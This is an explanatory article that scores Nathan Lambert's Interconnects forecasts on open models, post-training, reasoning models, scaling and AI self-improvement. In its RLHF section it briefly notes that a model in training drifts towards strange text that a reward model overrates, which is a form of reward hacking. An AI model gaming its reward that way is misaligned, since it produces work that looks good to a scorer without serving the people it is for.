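# Nathan Lambert's year-end AI predictions on Interconnects and how they turned out

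## What the year-end posts are and how their forecasts can be checked

Interconnects is a newsletter about AI language models and how developers train them. Nathan Lambert, who trains such models, turned it from a hobby into a weekly commitment soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by mid-2026 it had passed 70,000 subscribers. Many of its readers work at AI labs or in policy, and the US House of Representatives' AI task force cited it in a 2024 report. Lambert ends each year by reviewing what he has written, and in some of these reviews he also says what he expects next year. He makes these forecasts in passing, without probabilities and often without dates, so checking them takes some care.

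### Lambert's work and his stake in open models

Lambert studied electrical engineering and went to Berkeley in 2017 for a doctorate on microscopic machines, but switched to AI after he arrived. In 2022 he joined Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models. In *Farewell Ai2*, an Interconnects post about his career, he writes that he wasted his time at Hugging Face until ChatGPT came out. He then wrote a blog post on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer. The post went viral, and Hugging Face had him form a team to work on RLHF.

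From October 2023 until June 2026 he worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab in Seattle. His first success there was RewardBench, a test for the models that score answers during RLHF. The bigger projects were Tülu 3 and the Olmo models, which Ai2 released with their data and code so that other researchers could study or rebuild them. For Tülu 3 the team took the raw version of Meta's Llama 3 and tried to turn it into a better assistant than the one Meta had made from it. He now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open AI research.

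In the summer of 2025 Lambert also started a campaign, the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). He first called it "The American DeepSeek Project", after the Chinese company whose free models had startled the industry that January. His review of that year, Interconnects (2025), describes the project as the case for immediate investment in centers that build American open models.

So he has a stake in what he forecasts, including a modest financial one. According to the disclosures in Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, the newsletter's "about" page, he invests only in index funds and since June 2026 has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, which builds open models, and Mercor, which supplies AI labs with training data made by human experts. In Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), he says he would quit either role if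 he felt unable to speak his mind. At that point the newsletter had about 900 paying subscribers, and its bank balance had been near zero for months.

Lambert's larger stake is in one of his three stated goals, a "vibrant and diverse" ecosystem of open models, which he has worked toward for years. His campaign for public investment in American open models benefits from good news about what open models can do, but also from bad news about how far the American ones trail, so this stake doesn't necessarily make him an optimist. He also believes that making a forecast can help it come true. "When you write a plan that is feasible, the world bends towards that plan," he wrote on leaving Ai2. When he predicts something about American open models after mid-2025, he is predicting an outcome that he is trying to change, and he may be glad if a gloomy forecast turns out to be wrong.

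### The vocabulary of the forecasts

A trained language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight. A hospital can download Alibaba's Qwen and run it on its own machines, so patient records stay in the building. With a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the hospital has to send every question to computers that the developer controls. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers also release the training data and code, as Ai2 does with Olmo. He used the term more loosely in his earlier reviews, where he counted Meta's Llama as open-source AI even though Meta did not release its training data. Below, "open" in his forecasts means open-weight unless he says otherwise.

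Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. A "base" model, which has not had post-training, may well respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because one quiz question often follows another in its training text. After post-training, it answers "Paris."

RLHF is one kind of post-training. In a talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes the standard 2022 recipe in three steps. First, the model learns to imitate human-written answers. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will pick. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For example, if people keep choosing the warmer of two apology letters, the model learns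 to write warmer ones.

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Most of the training behind this uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and his Tülu 3 colleagues coined. The reward comes from a program that checks the result, rather than from a model of human preferences. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) gives mathematics and code as the typical cases. If the answer to a competition problem is 204, for example, the model writes out its working and is rewarded only if its final answer is 204. Over many such problems, it learns to try different approaches and check its own steps. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model, and DeepSeek released R1 with open weights in January 2025.

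Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training Llama on about 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. Labs also distill their own models. In recipes that Lambert dates to 2026, a developer trains several specialist "teachers" and then combines their skills in a single "student." A forecast about distillation can concern either copying from a rival or ordinary engineering inside one company, so a reader checking it needs to know which.

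### What each post contains

The series begins with Interconnects (2023), which sorts that year's 55 posts by topic and has a short section near the top headed "Brief 2024 predictions." Less of it is prediction than the heading promises. Two of its four bullet points are about 2023: a shortage of good data had held back open post-training, and most builders had stopped trying to equal ChatGPT. Another complains that scientists have too little influence and hopes for better outlets. What remains, together with the sentences that lead into the list, comes to about five forecasts:

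- 2024 would look "pretty similar" to 2023 in how the field operates.
- The US election would make regulation unlikely and polarized.
- New open models would keep arriving every week until their makers had to concentrate on raising money.
- No single creator of open models would dominate.
- Momentum in open models would go with local devices, such as those Apple makes, more than with ever-larger models.

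A sixth forecast appears in a plan for the newsletter. Lambert thought his first article of 2024 would probably explain why the open-source GPT-4 would be worse than GPT-4. He also discussed his 2024 predictions in an interview with the journalist Sharon Goldman, and VentureBeat published part of it.

The next review, Interconnects (2024), has no predictions section, and its remarks about 2025 are scattered among the statistics and links. Lambert writes that reasoning models are progressing very fast and will bring "dramatic changes." He also expects that Meta will probably release Llama 4, perhaps with a more awkward license or without the largest model. He does not revisit his list of predictions from the year before. He observes that Llama is gaining market share and that open-source AI is consolidating around fewer players, but does not mention that he had made a prediction about exactly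 this a year earlier. He comes closest to grading himself when he admits that the pressure from China's DeepSeek and Qwen was one of his "unexpected stories of 2024."

By the following December, the review had become mostly an index. It lists 80 Interconnects posts from 2025 under headings, with stars beside Lambert's favorites. His comments about 2026 are mostly about himself. He wants to use open models more, doubts he will write more than he did in 2025, and will keep covering Chinese models. Readers can't use these comments to test his judgment about AI. He also does not grade his remarks about 2025.

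Lambert assesses some of his earlier posts in the notes beside the links. At the end of 2023, he wrote that his doubts about startups selling AI agents had "aged well," since most of the startups had narrowed their targets. A year later, he called his first explanation of how o1 worked outdated. In 2025, he noted that GPT-5 confirmed his view of slow, consistent progress. These assessments are honest enough, but he chose which posts to comment on, so they are not a systematic record of his accuracy.

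The explicit forecasts for 2026 are in a separate post, *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert, 2025), published on December 14, 2025. Florian Brand works with Lambert on the newsletter's regular roundups of open models. The free part of the post picks the year's most influential releases and ranks the organizations behind them. It ends with a section headed "Predictions for 2026," which has a paragraph on how far open models have come and half a sentence introducing the talking points Brand and Lambert expect before the paywall cuts it off. Only paying subscribers can check the list of predictions, and a tally that leaves it out could make Lambert's record look better or worse than it is.

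For 2026, the public record therefore has to come from posts he wrote during the year. Interconnects' *Sitemap* (2026) lists several with forward-looking titles, including "My bets on open models, mid-2026." Those bets are less of a test than forecasts made in December 2025 would have been, because Lambert had already seen some months of 2026 when he made them. If he keeps up the habit, his review of 2026 is due later this December.

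### How to score a loose forecast

Each forecast in the following sections gets one of five marks, based on events up to December 5, 2026.

- Held: what he described happened, in the period he gave or clearly implied.
- Partly held: one part of the forecast came true and another did not, or it comes out right on one fair reading of his words and wrong on another.
- Failed: the period ended and events went the other way.
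- Not yet due: the period is still running.
- Too vague to score: no outcome would plainly have counted against it.

The forecast that 2024 would look "pretty similar" to 2023 belongs under the last of these, since anyone could find enough similarity to defend it. The forecast of weekly model releases is hard to check for a different reason. If the releases stop, Lambert can still defend it by saying that the models' makers had to raise money. A fair score would depend only on whether the releases continue, ignoring the exception for fundraising.

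Lambert's own verdict, where he has given one, is separate from the mark. The two can differ without anyone being dishonest, because he knows what he meant and a reader has only what he wrote. For example, he counts the agent startups' narrower targets as proof that he was right to be bearish, but someone who took "bearish" to mean that the companies would fail would want to know how many had closed.

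Reading too much into single words would also be a mistake, because Lambert describes his writing as raw and sometimes off the cuff, and said in 2023 that he did very little editing. He attaches no probabilities to his forecasts, so readers can't check whether things he thought 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Counting correct forecasts treats safe and daring ones alike, so it matters how surprising each one was when he made it.

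In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) gives an exact way to measure how far an open model is behind the frontier, meaning the best closed models of the day. He takes the open model's score on a broad index of benchmarks, finds the OpenAI or Anthropic model that it has finally surpassed, and counts the time since that model came out. By this measure, Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon had released the day before, was six months behind, according to the transcript on radio.dk. A forecast stated this way could be checked using the index and the models' release dates.

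Most of the year-end forecasts need to be made more precise before they can be checked. One example is "2024 will truly have no one dominant open LLM creator" (an LLM is a large language model). It has a date, and the candidates are clear enough, since they are the companies and labs that release open models, but "dominant" is undefined.

"Dominate" could reasonably refer to adoption, meaning that developers download a creator's models more than anyone else's and build on them more often. It could also refer to quality, meaning that a creator's models are clearly better than every other open model for most of the year. Brand and Lambert's figures for 2025 show a single leader in adoption, Qwen, which had overtaken Llama both in total downloads and as the model developers most often used as a base for their own versions. For quality, they put DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker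 of the Kimi models, in the top tier. If Lambert had made the same forecast for 2025, it would have been wrong about adoption but right about quality.

Even the adoption test depends on the definition of dominance and on which downloads are counted. A model family can rank first in downloads without having more than half of them, so someone who thinks dominance requires a majority would need to know Qwen's share before judging the forecast wrong. Total downloads also build up over a model's whole life, which favors early releases, so checking a forecast about one calendar year requires counting only that year's downloads.

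## Forecasts about open models in 2024 and 2025

When Lambert predicted that 2024 would have no dominant creator of open models, the French startup Mistral was close to being one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts the adapted versions of each company's models that developers upload to Hugging Face. In December 2023, 57% of the new ones were based on Mistral's models, and that same month Lambert had called its Mixtral the best open model. He was therefore predicting a change, which made the forecast bolder than it looks now.

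### Did anyone dominate in 2024?

Mistral's lead faded once Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Meta led in the second half of the year but never had a majority. Its highest monthly share of new adaptations was 44%, in August. This measure excludes older adaptations, so it suits a forecast about a single year.

No company led on quality throughout 2024. On Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, China's best open model overtook America's in December, when DeepSeek released V3. Lambert's post "The end of the 'best open LLM'", published that year, described how open models were splitting into size classes for different users.

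Some of Lambert's other writing suggests that Llama did dominate. In the Interconnects post *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*, he expected Llama 3.1 to be "the default model for most people." At the end of 2024, Interconnects also noted consolidation around Llama and a few others, which Lambert attributed to the rising cost of keeping up.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measures concentration with a standard index from economics, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 if one developer has every download and 0.5 if two have half each. It fell steeply in early 2024 and began to rise again only in 2025. But the data include image and speech models, so part of the fall came from hobbyists adapting image generators, which has little to do with who leads in language models.

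The forecast was right if dominance means a majority of use or a year-long lead in quality, but wrong if being most developers' default counts as dominance.

### The other calls for 2024

New open models kept arriving every week, as Lambert had forecast. By April, he was writing about "open LLM model fatigue" in Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024). He and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, or roughly eight a week, though that counts each size of a model separately and the pace in 2024 may have been slower than the average. Databricks, a data company, did largely stop releasing open models in 2024, but in his year-end review Lambert attributes this to cost rather than fundraising.

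Open models did gain momentum from local devices, as Lambert had forecast, but also from larger models. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison describes running a version of Llama 3.3 on his laptop that he considered as good as GPT-4. He had thought a model that good would need a server with at least one $40,000 chip. Meanwhile, Meta's largest open model grew from 70 billion parameters (the numbers in the model's file) to 405 billion. According to Longpre and colleagues, the average size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median only grew from 326 million to 406 million. Most users stayed with small models while a minority moved to very large ones.

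This forecast partly held, but Apple, the device maker Lambert had named, did less for open models than the forecast implied. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features announced in June 2024, relies mainly on Apple's own models, and Lambert noted at the end of the year that users still didn't have all of it.

Lambert told VentureBeat (2023) that election politics would slow efforts to regulate AI. Congress passed no general AI law in 2024, but Colorado passed a law in May about AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. The veto only weakly supports the "polarized" part of Lambert's forecast, since the governor and the bill's author were both Democrats. *Explore every episode of Interconnects* lists an October 2 episode in which Lambert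 discussed the veto.

The forecast was correct about national law in the US, but it was a safe prediction and didn't help predict what open models would face elsewhere. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and Meta blocked European users from its Llama 3.2 models the next month. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) attributes such restrictions partly to side effects of the Act.

At the start of January, Interconnects' *It's 2024 and they just want to learn* (2024) predicted that Llama 3, Mistral-Medium, Gemini Ultra and a new OpenAI model would "almost surely" arrive during the year, and that the OpenAI model wouldn't be called GPT-5. Google released Gemini Ultra in February and Meta released Llama 3 in April. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, and Lambert was discussing it with Schneider (2024) in *ChinaTalk* by the 17th. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year, as Willison remarked on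 Latent Space's *[Ride Home] Simon Willison*. Mistral-Medium is hard to score because Mistral was already selling access to it in December 2023, and Lambert doesn't say what kind of release he meant.

The predictions on the list came true, but most of them took little foresight. Google had already announced Gemini Ultra, and VentureBeat was reporting rumors that Llama 3 would come out in the first half of the year. Only the remark about GPT-5 had much risk of being wrong. Lambert made it because he expected the new model to mostly use the same architecture as GPT-4, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to check that.

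In the same post, Lambert said he did not expect a "minor disaster" in 2024 that would give much more credence to AI safety concerns, because models were not yet deeply integrated into computing infrastructure. No such disaster happened, so this prediction held too. Meta's tests of its largest model that year also found little immediate danger from misuse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 62 volunteers did not do significantly better at simulated hacking with the model than with the internet alone, and that teams planning fictitious chemical or biological attacks got no significant help from it either.

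### The open model that matched GPT-4

Many people expected an open model to equal GPT-4 in 2024, and the head of Mistral had promised one. Lambert agreed that an open model would match GPT-4's test scores but doubted that the scores would mean much. In *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's*, Lambert (2024) says that matching them by March or April, about a year after GPT-4 came out, would be a huge achievement. But he thought an open model as useful as GPT-4 was still a long way off, because open developers were far behind at RLHF and had little data on what people prefer. They were also competing with ChatGPT, a product with other software around its model, such as a separate system for catching offensive requests, while an open release was usually just the weights.

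The scores came on July 23, 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B. Matuschak, in *LLaMa*, puts it 2 percentage points above the original GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 22 points above it on HumanEval, a programming test. That was about 16 months after GPT-4's release. Meta's paper compares the model with newer rivals, including a January 2024 version of GPT-4:

| Test (% correct) | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (Jan. 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
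|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder general exam) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Across all 16 tests in the paper's main comparison, Llama beat this version of GPT-4 on 14 and GPT-4o on nine.

It is harder to judge how useful Llama 3.1 405B was. Early feedback collected in *llama llama 3 405b* suggested that it was worse than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet for someone who just wanted a chatbot, but those models were newer than the original GPT-4, which Lambert had chosen for comparison. In July he wrote that Llama 3.1 405B was "directly in the ballpark" of GPT-4o and Claude 3, and the following year he called it the first open-weight model to compete with GPT-4. Both comments conflict with the idea that it was still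 much less useful than the original GPT-4. His forecast was therefore right about the scores, but right about usefulness only if the comparison is with the best closed models of mid-2024.

OpenAI's o1-preview moved the frontier again in September 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a benchmark called WeirdML, describes it as completely eclipsing earlier models. Open developers caught up with GPT-4o in December with DeepSeek V3, but GPT-4o was no longer the leading model by then. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5 on a composite of four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*.

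### Llama 4 and the end of Meta's lead

Lambert's outlook for open models in 2025 was mostly about Llama 4, which he expected to come "potentially with more restrictions" on its license or its largest model.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. It also previewed Behemoth, which had about two trillion parameters, five times as many as Maverick. Meta's head of generative AI, quoted by Willison in *llama 4*, said that Behemoth was "still training." Meta never released it and, according to Lockwood in *llama 4*, abandoned it because it performed poorly. "Restrictions" suggests a company holding back a good model, so the word doesn't quite fit, but the public still didn't get the biggest model.

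Llama 4's license was burdensome. Anyone who released a model built with Llama had to put "Llama" in its name, and commercial users had to display "Built with Llama." Llama 3 had carried similar terms. Lambert reads the European restriction as a ban on using the models' vision features, while *llama does not look good 4 anything* takes it to mean that European companies got no license. The competition had changed since Llama 3, because DeepSeek was now releasing its flagship model under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. Two weeks after Llama 4 came out, Willison (2025) thought Meta's terms could be the deciding factor in choosing another model.

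The Llama 4 forecast held, partly because it included the word "potentially," but it missed a more important change, that developers would care less about what Meta released. In his post on the launch, Lambert concluded that "Llama is no longer the open standard." He complained that Meta had advertised a high Arena score from a chat version it did not release. He also thought Meta had built the wrong models. Academics and hobbyists want models in many sizes, including small ones that fit in limited memory. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came in seven sizes, while the smaller of the two Llama 4 models had 109 billion parameters.

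On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to the model they choose, Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of the text going through open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter gave them figures only for each month's ten most-used open models, so some use of Llama may not have been counted. On Hugging Face, Llama's share of new adaptations had fallen to 11% by February 2026.

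Lambert had explained in July 2024 how this could happen. He wrote that users could switch models easily, so Meta would have to keep training better ones, at great expense, to keep its position. In April 2024, he had called the open ecosystem the healthiest it had ever been and "probably the healthiest it will be," because Llama 4 might cost close to a billion dollars, which only big technology companies could afford. That forecast was wrong by his own later account, since in December 2025 he and Brand called the year "seminal" for open models and wrote that their capabilities had accelerated immensely.

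### The Chinese models missing from the outlook

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, about three weeks after Lambert's outlook. Qwen 3 followed in April and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in July. Brand and Lambert named these three the most influential open models of 2025. They credit R1 with showing that a small team could push the field forward, and its MIT license with leading other Chinese labs to release their models just as freely.

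Pressure from DeepSeek and Qwen had already surprised Lambert in 2024, and he and Brand later dated Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 that September. But his review contains no forecast about either company. The omission isn't a wrong prediction, but it would have led anyone relying on his outlook to spend early 2025 watching Meta instead.

By Lambert and Brand's count, total downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in late July 2025. Qwen alone overtook Llama in September, by 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million, and by the following March it had nearly twice as many as Llama. Lambert campaigns for American open models, so it helps that Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, found the same shift. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%, with most of the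 rest going to individuals and online groups.

Brand and Lambert also sorted the developers of open models into six tiers according to what they contributed in 2025. DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot AI are in the top tier, and Zhipu and MiniMax are in the second. All five are Chinese. The highest-placed American companies, IBM, NVIDIA and Google, are in the third tier. Meta is in the last, among the "honorable mentions." Brand and Lambert write that it was "weird to place" because of reports that it would release proprietary models in future. The ranking is their own judgment of one year's work and is a poor guide to how many people were still using older models. Llama remained second in total downloads in March 2026, largely because of models that Meta had released in 2024.

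## Forecasts about post-training and reasoning models

Lambert's outlook for the open-model market did not anticipate DeepSeek R1, but R1's training method was close to the one he had begun describing a few weeks before its release. He took a year to reach that view and publicly reversed his position along the way. The 2023 Interconnects review attributed the limits of open post-training to shortages of good instruction and preference data and of strong reward models. That August, Lambert had written that direct preference optimization (DPO), then a new alternative to standard RLHF, "may not be the final solution."

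### From human preferences to checkable answers

In RLHF, the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. A one-point gap means 73%, and a two-point gap means 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because otherwise it drifts towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

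In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues showed how to skip the reward model. They give each answer the score β × log(p/p₀), where p is the answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Training then fits these scores to people's choices with the same formula as before, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO takes little compute because the model doesn't generate answers during training, but for the same reason it learns only from answers already collected.

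RLVR still uses reinforcement learning, but a program scores the answers instead of a reward model. It needs no preference data from people comparing answers, but it works only where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

Lambert and his colleagues used DPO and RLVR together in *Tülu 3* (2024). For their smaller model, they started with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. They trained it to imitate about 940,000 example answers, then used DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs, and finally used RLVR on about 30,000 prompts containing mathematics problems or instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

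| Test (score) | After imitation | After DPO | After RLVR | Meta's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |

So an open recipe with enough data could beat Meta's, as the 2023 diagnosis implied. But open developers got past the shortage of preference data partly by using a closed model, GPT-4o, instead of people to grade the answers in the preference pairs. In *Lecture 7* of his RLHF course, Lambert explains that synthetic data became useful in post-training only once models of GPT-4's class existed, because Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too unreliable.

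At that point, the doubt about DPO didn't look especially prescient, since DPO had added 4 points to Tülu 3's average and RLVR only 0.4. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that reinforcement learning could achieve much more. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took its V3 base model, skipped imitation, and rewarded only correct final answers and the right output format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

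R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, none of which used DPO. DeepSeek trained the model to imitate a few thousand readable examples, used reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and then trained it to imitate about 800,000 more examples, most of them reasoning that an earlier version of the model had written. In a last round of reinforcement learning, programs checked the reasoning problems while reward models scored other answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

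Lambert's doubt about DPO held, though he had hedged it with "may not be". Interconnects outlines the training recipes for three 2026 models: Zhipu's GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. All three alternate imitation with reinforcement learning, and none of the outlines includes a DPO stage.

The diagnosis of the shortages was only partly right. It reasonably explained why open chatbots lagged in 2023, but collecting more preference data would not have produced R1. Lambert came to think that standard RLHF mostly controls style, and at the end of 2024 he pointed out that 80% of Llama 3.1's preference data was general chat.

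### The o1 correction

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a method called Q\*, which could solve grade-school mathematics problems and had excited the company's researchers. In *The Q\* hypothesis*, Lambert (2023) tried to work out what it was from its name and published research. He proposed that OpenAI had a model write a branching tree of reasoning steps, scored each step with a "process reward model," and trained on the results. He thought the scoring would take enormous computing power, which fitted a detail in the Reuters story. He had first guessed that Q\* was a search over the turns of a conversation, but he now thought that was almost certainly wrong.

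When o1 came out the following September, he kept most of this theory. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* describes a model that writes several candidates for each reasoning step, rates them, and continues from the best. He based this partly on the price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens (word fragments), as much as Anthropic had charged for its largest model, and $60 per million output tokens. Lambert doubted that o1 was any bigger than GPT-4o, so he inferred that the price covered candidates that users never saw. An OpenAI representative had said that o1 was a "model" and "not a system," but Lambert thought this description might be incomplete.

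In early December he argued the opposite. His Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) starts from a lecture by the computer scientist Sasha Rush, who had listed four possible ingredients of o1: guessing and checking, rewards for each step, explicit search, and learning to correct mistakes. Lambert argued for dropping the step rewards and the search from the list. That left one model, trained at large scale on problems with checkable answers, that writes a single long chain of text. He still thought OpenAI used other models to find where a failed attempt had gone wrong and to suggest a better next step.

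Under the two explanations, the model handles mistakes differently. Suppose it drops a minus sign in the third line of a proof. With tree search, the model writes several versions of that line, and a scorer can discard the bad one before the model continues. In Lambert's later account, the model writes only one version, so the error stays in the text, but the model may write "wait, let me check that" a few lines later and fix it. It learned to do this because attempts that included such checks more often reached the right answer and earned the reward. Lambert had seen these phrases appear in Tülu 3 when his team ran RLVR for longer than was useful.

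He also had to explain a chart in which o1's accuracy rose steadily as it used more computing power on each question. In September he had taken the chart as a sign that OpenAI could widen or deepen a search. In December he pointed out that anyone could draw the same chart without search by asking a model each question many times and sorting the answers by length.

OpenAI announced o3 later that month, and Lambert used its figures to make a better argument. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3's strongest setting cost roughly $5,000 per puzzle. At o1's prices that would buy about 80 million tokens, far too many for one chain of text, and François Chollet, who created the puzzles, speculated that o3 was searching through possible chains. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) divides those tokens by the 1,024 attempts OpenAI made at each puzzle, which leaves about 78,000 per attempt, few enough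 for one model to write in a single chain. OpenAI could then submit the most common answer. In a footnote, Lambert admits that his first o1 post made the same mistake as Chollet.

The R1 paper supported the December explanation the next month. DeepSeek reported that it had tried process reward models and tree search without success. It had trouble defining a single "step" in general reasoning, and text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. OpenAI has never published the full details of how it trained o1, so R1 can't prove how o1 was made, but it does show that a model can match o1's results without step rewards or tree search.

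Lambert deserves credit for reversing himself before R1 appeared. In his year-end review, he describes the error a little more mildly than in the footnote, saying of the September post that "this is now outdated." But nothing about o1 had changed in those three months, and the explanation was probably wrong when he published it. The September post was the most-viewed Interconnects post of 2024, and the correction was third. One reader commented under the correction that OpenAI's statements had suggested a single model, but that Lambert's earlier posts had made search seem possible.

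Lambert's mistaken theory of how o1 worked also led to a bad forecast. In September, he expected an open copy of o1 to be harder to make than an open copy of ChatGPT, partly because open developers would need good process reward models. But R1 came out four months after o1-preview, while open developers had needed about a year to match the original ChatGPT. In the same post, he correctly predicted that ChatGPT would eventually absorb o1 and send each question to the right model, which GPT-5 did in August 2025.

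### "Dramatic changes" and the end of scaling

In his 2024 review, Lambert expected reasoning models to open up "dramatic changes in 2025." The prediction held, although he didn't specify what changes would count. He was more specific in the o3 post, where he expected o1-style models to become a default tool and said he needed to train one himself in 2025. Ai2 released Olmo 3 with a reasoning version that November.

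Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose quickly. In December 2024, OpenAI said o3 solved 25% of them, up from a previous best of 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the hardest ones would "resist AIs for several years at least." In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

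The review's other major claim was that "scaling as we know it is ending." If this meant that developers would stop gaining from larger models and more pretraining (the first stage, when a model learns to predict text), it was wrong. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, released the following July, had a trillion. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, attributed much of the improvement to better pretraining and rejected the idea that scaling was over. Lambert wrote in March 2026 that the industry was "scaling training compute massively."

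He probably meant something narrower, that pretraining on internet text would no longer be the main source of progress. According to the same review, the leading labs were increasing computing power fastest in post-training, and in his o3 post he guessed that o3 had a larger base model than o1. On this reading he was right. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) describes post-training as having gone from a fairly lightweight process to the "core lever" of frontier progress in 18 months. The headline version of his claim was wrong, though, if read as a prediction that large training runs would stop being worthwhile.

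### How fast would AI improve itself?

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which coding agents become AI researchers and speed up AI research a hundredfold or more within a few years. This is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls the scenario "very unlikely." Lambert argued that labs treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for practice data that closely resembles them, so rapidly rising scores exaggerate general progress. He also thought the hard part of AI research was messy, intuition-guided work with data, which agents optimizing for a single score would handle badly. He wrote that progress would be rapid but "not an obvious acceleration."

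A reader who thinks a rapid takeoff is likely commented under the post that *AI 2027* doesn't assume fast coding alone will transform research. It credits superhuman coders with a fivefold speedup, and estimates that humans working without AI help would need about five years to get from those coders to AI that can do all of the research, including the messy parts. The larger speedups come only after that. Lambert's argument about messy work therefore concerns how long it will take to reach that stage, and doesn't show that AI can't reach it.

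That August, GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected something close to human-level general intelligence. In *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, Lambert took the release as a sign that AI was on a "somewhat more traditional technological path," where price and product matter alongside raw ability. In his review that December, he treated GPT-5 as support for his view that progress would be slow and consistent.

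Progress has been consistent, but it is hard to call it "slow". The evaluator METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure for the best models was about an hour, and METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. At the seven-month rate, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks, where Lambert expected steady gains, but his forecast still only partly held.

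In March 2026 he gave his view a name. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors, but expects friction to stop the process from feeding on itself. Lambert lists three kinds of friction:

- Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers juggle many goals at once.
- Adding more agents brings diminishing returns.
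- People will keep deciding which projects get the computing power, and those decisions are political.

Lambert uses Amdahl's law, from computer architecture, to explain the diminishing returns. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast. If agents can take over 90% of a researcher's work, ten agents make the job go about five times as fast and a hundred make it go about nine times as fast. No number of agents can make it go more than ten times as fast, because the researcher still has to do the other 10%. Lambert also asks how many people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day.

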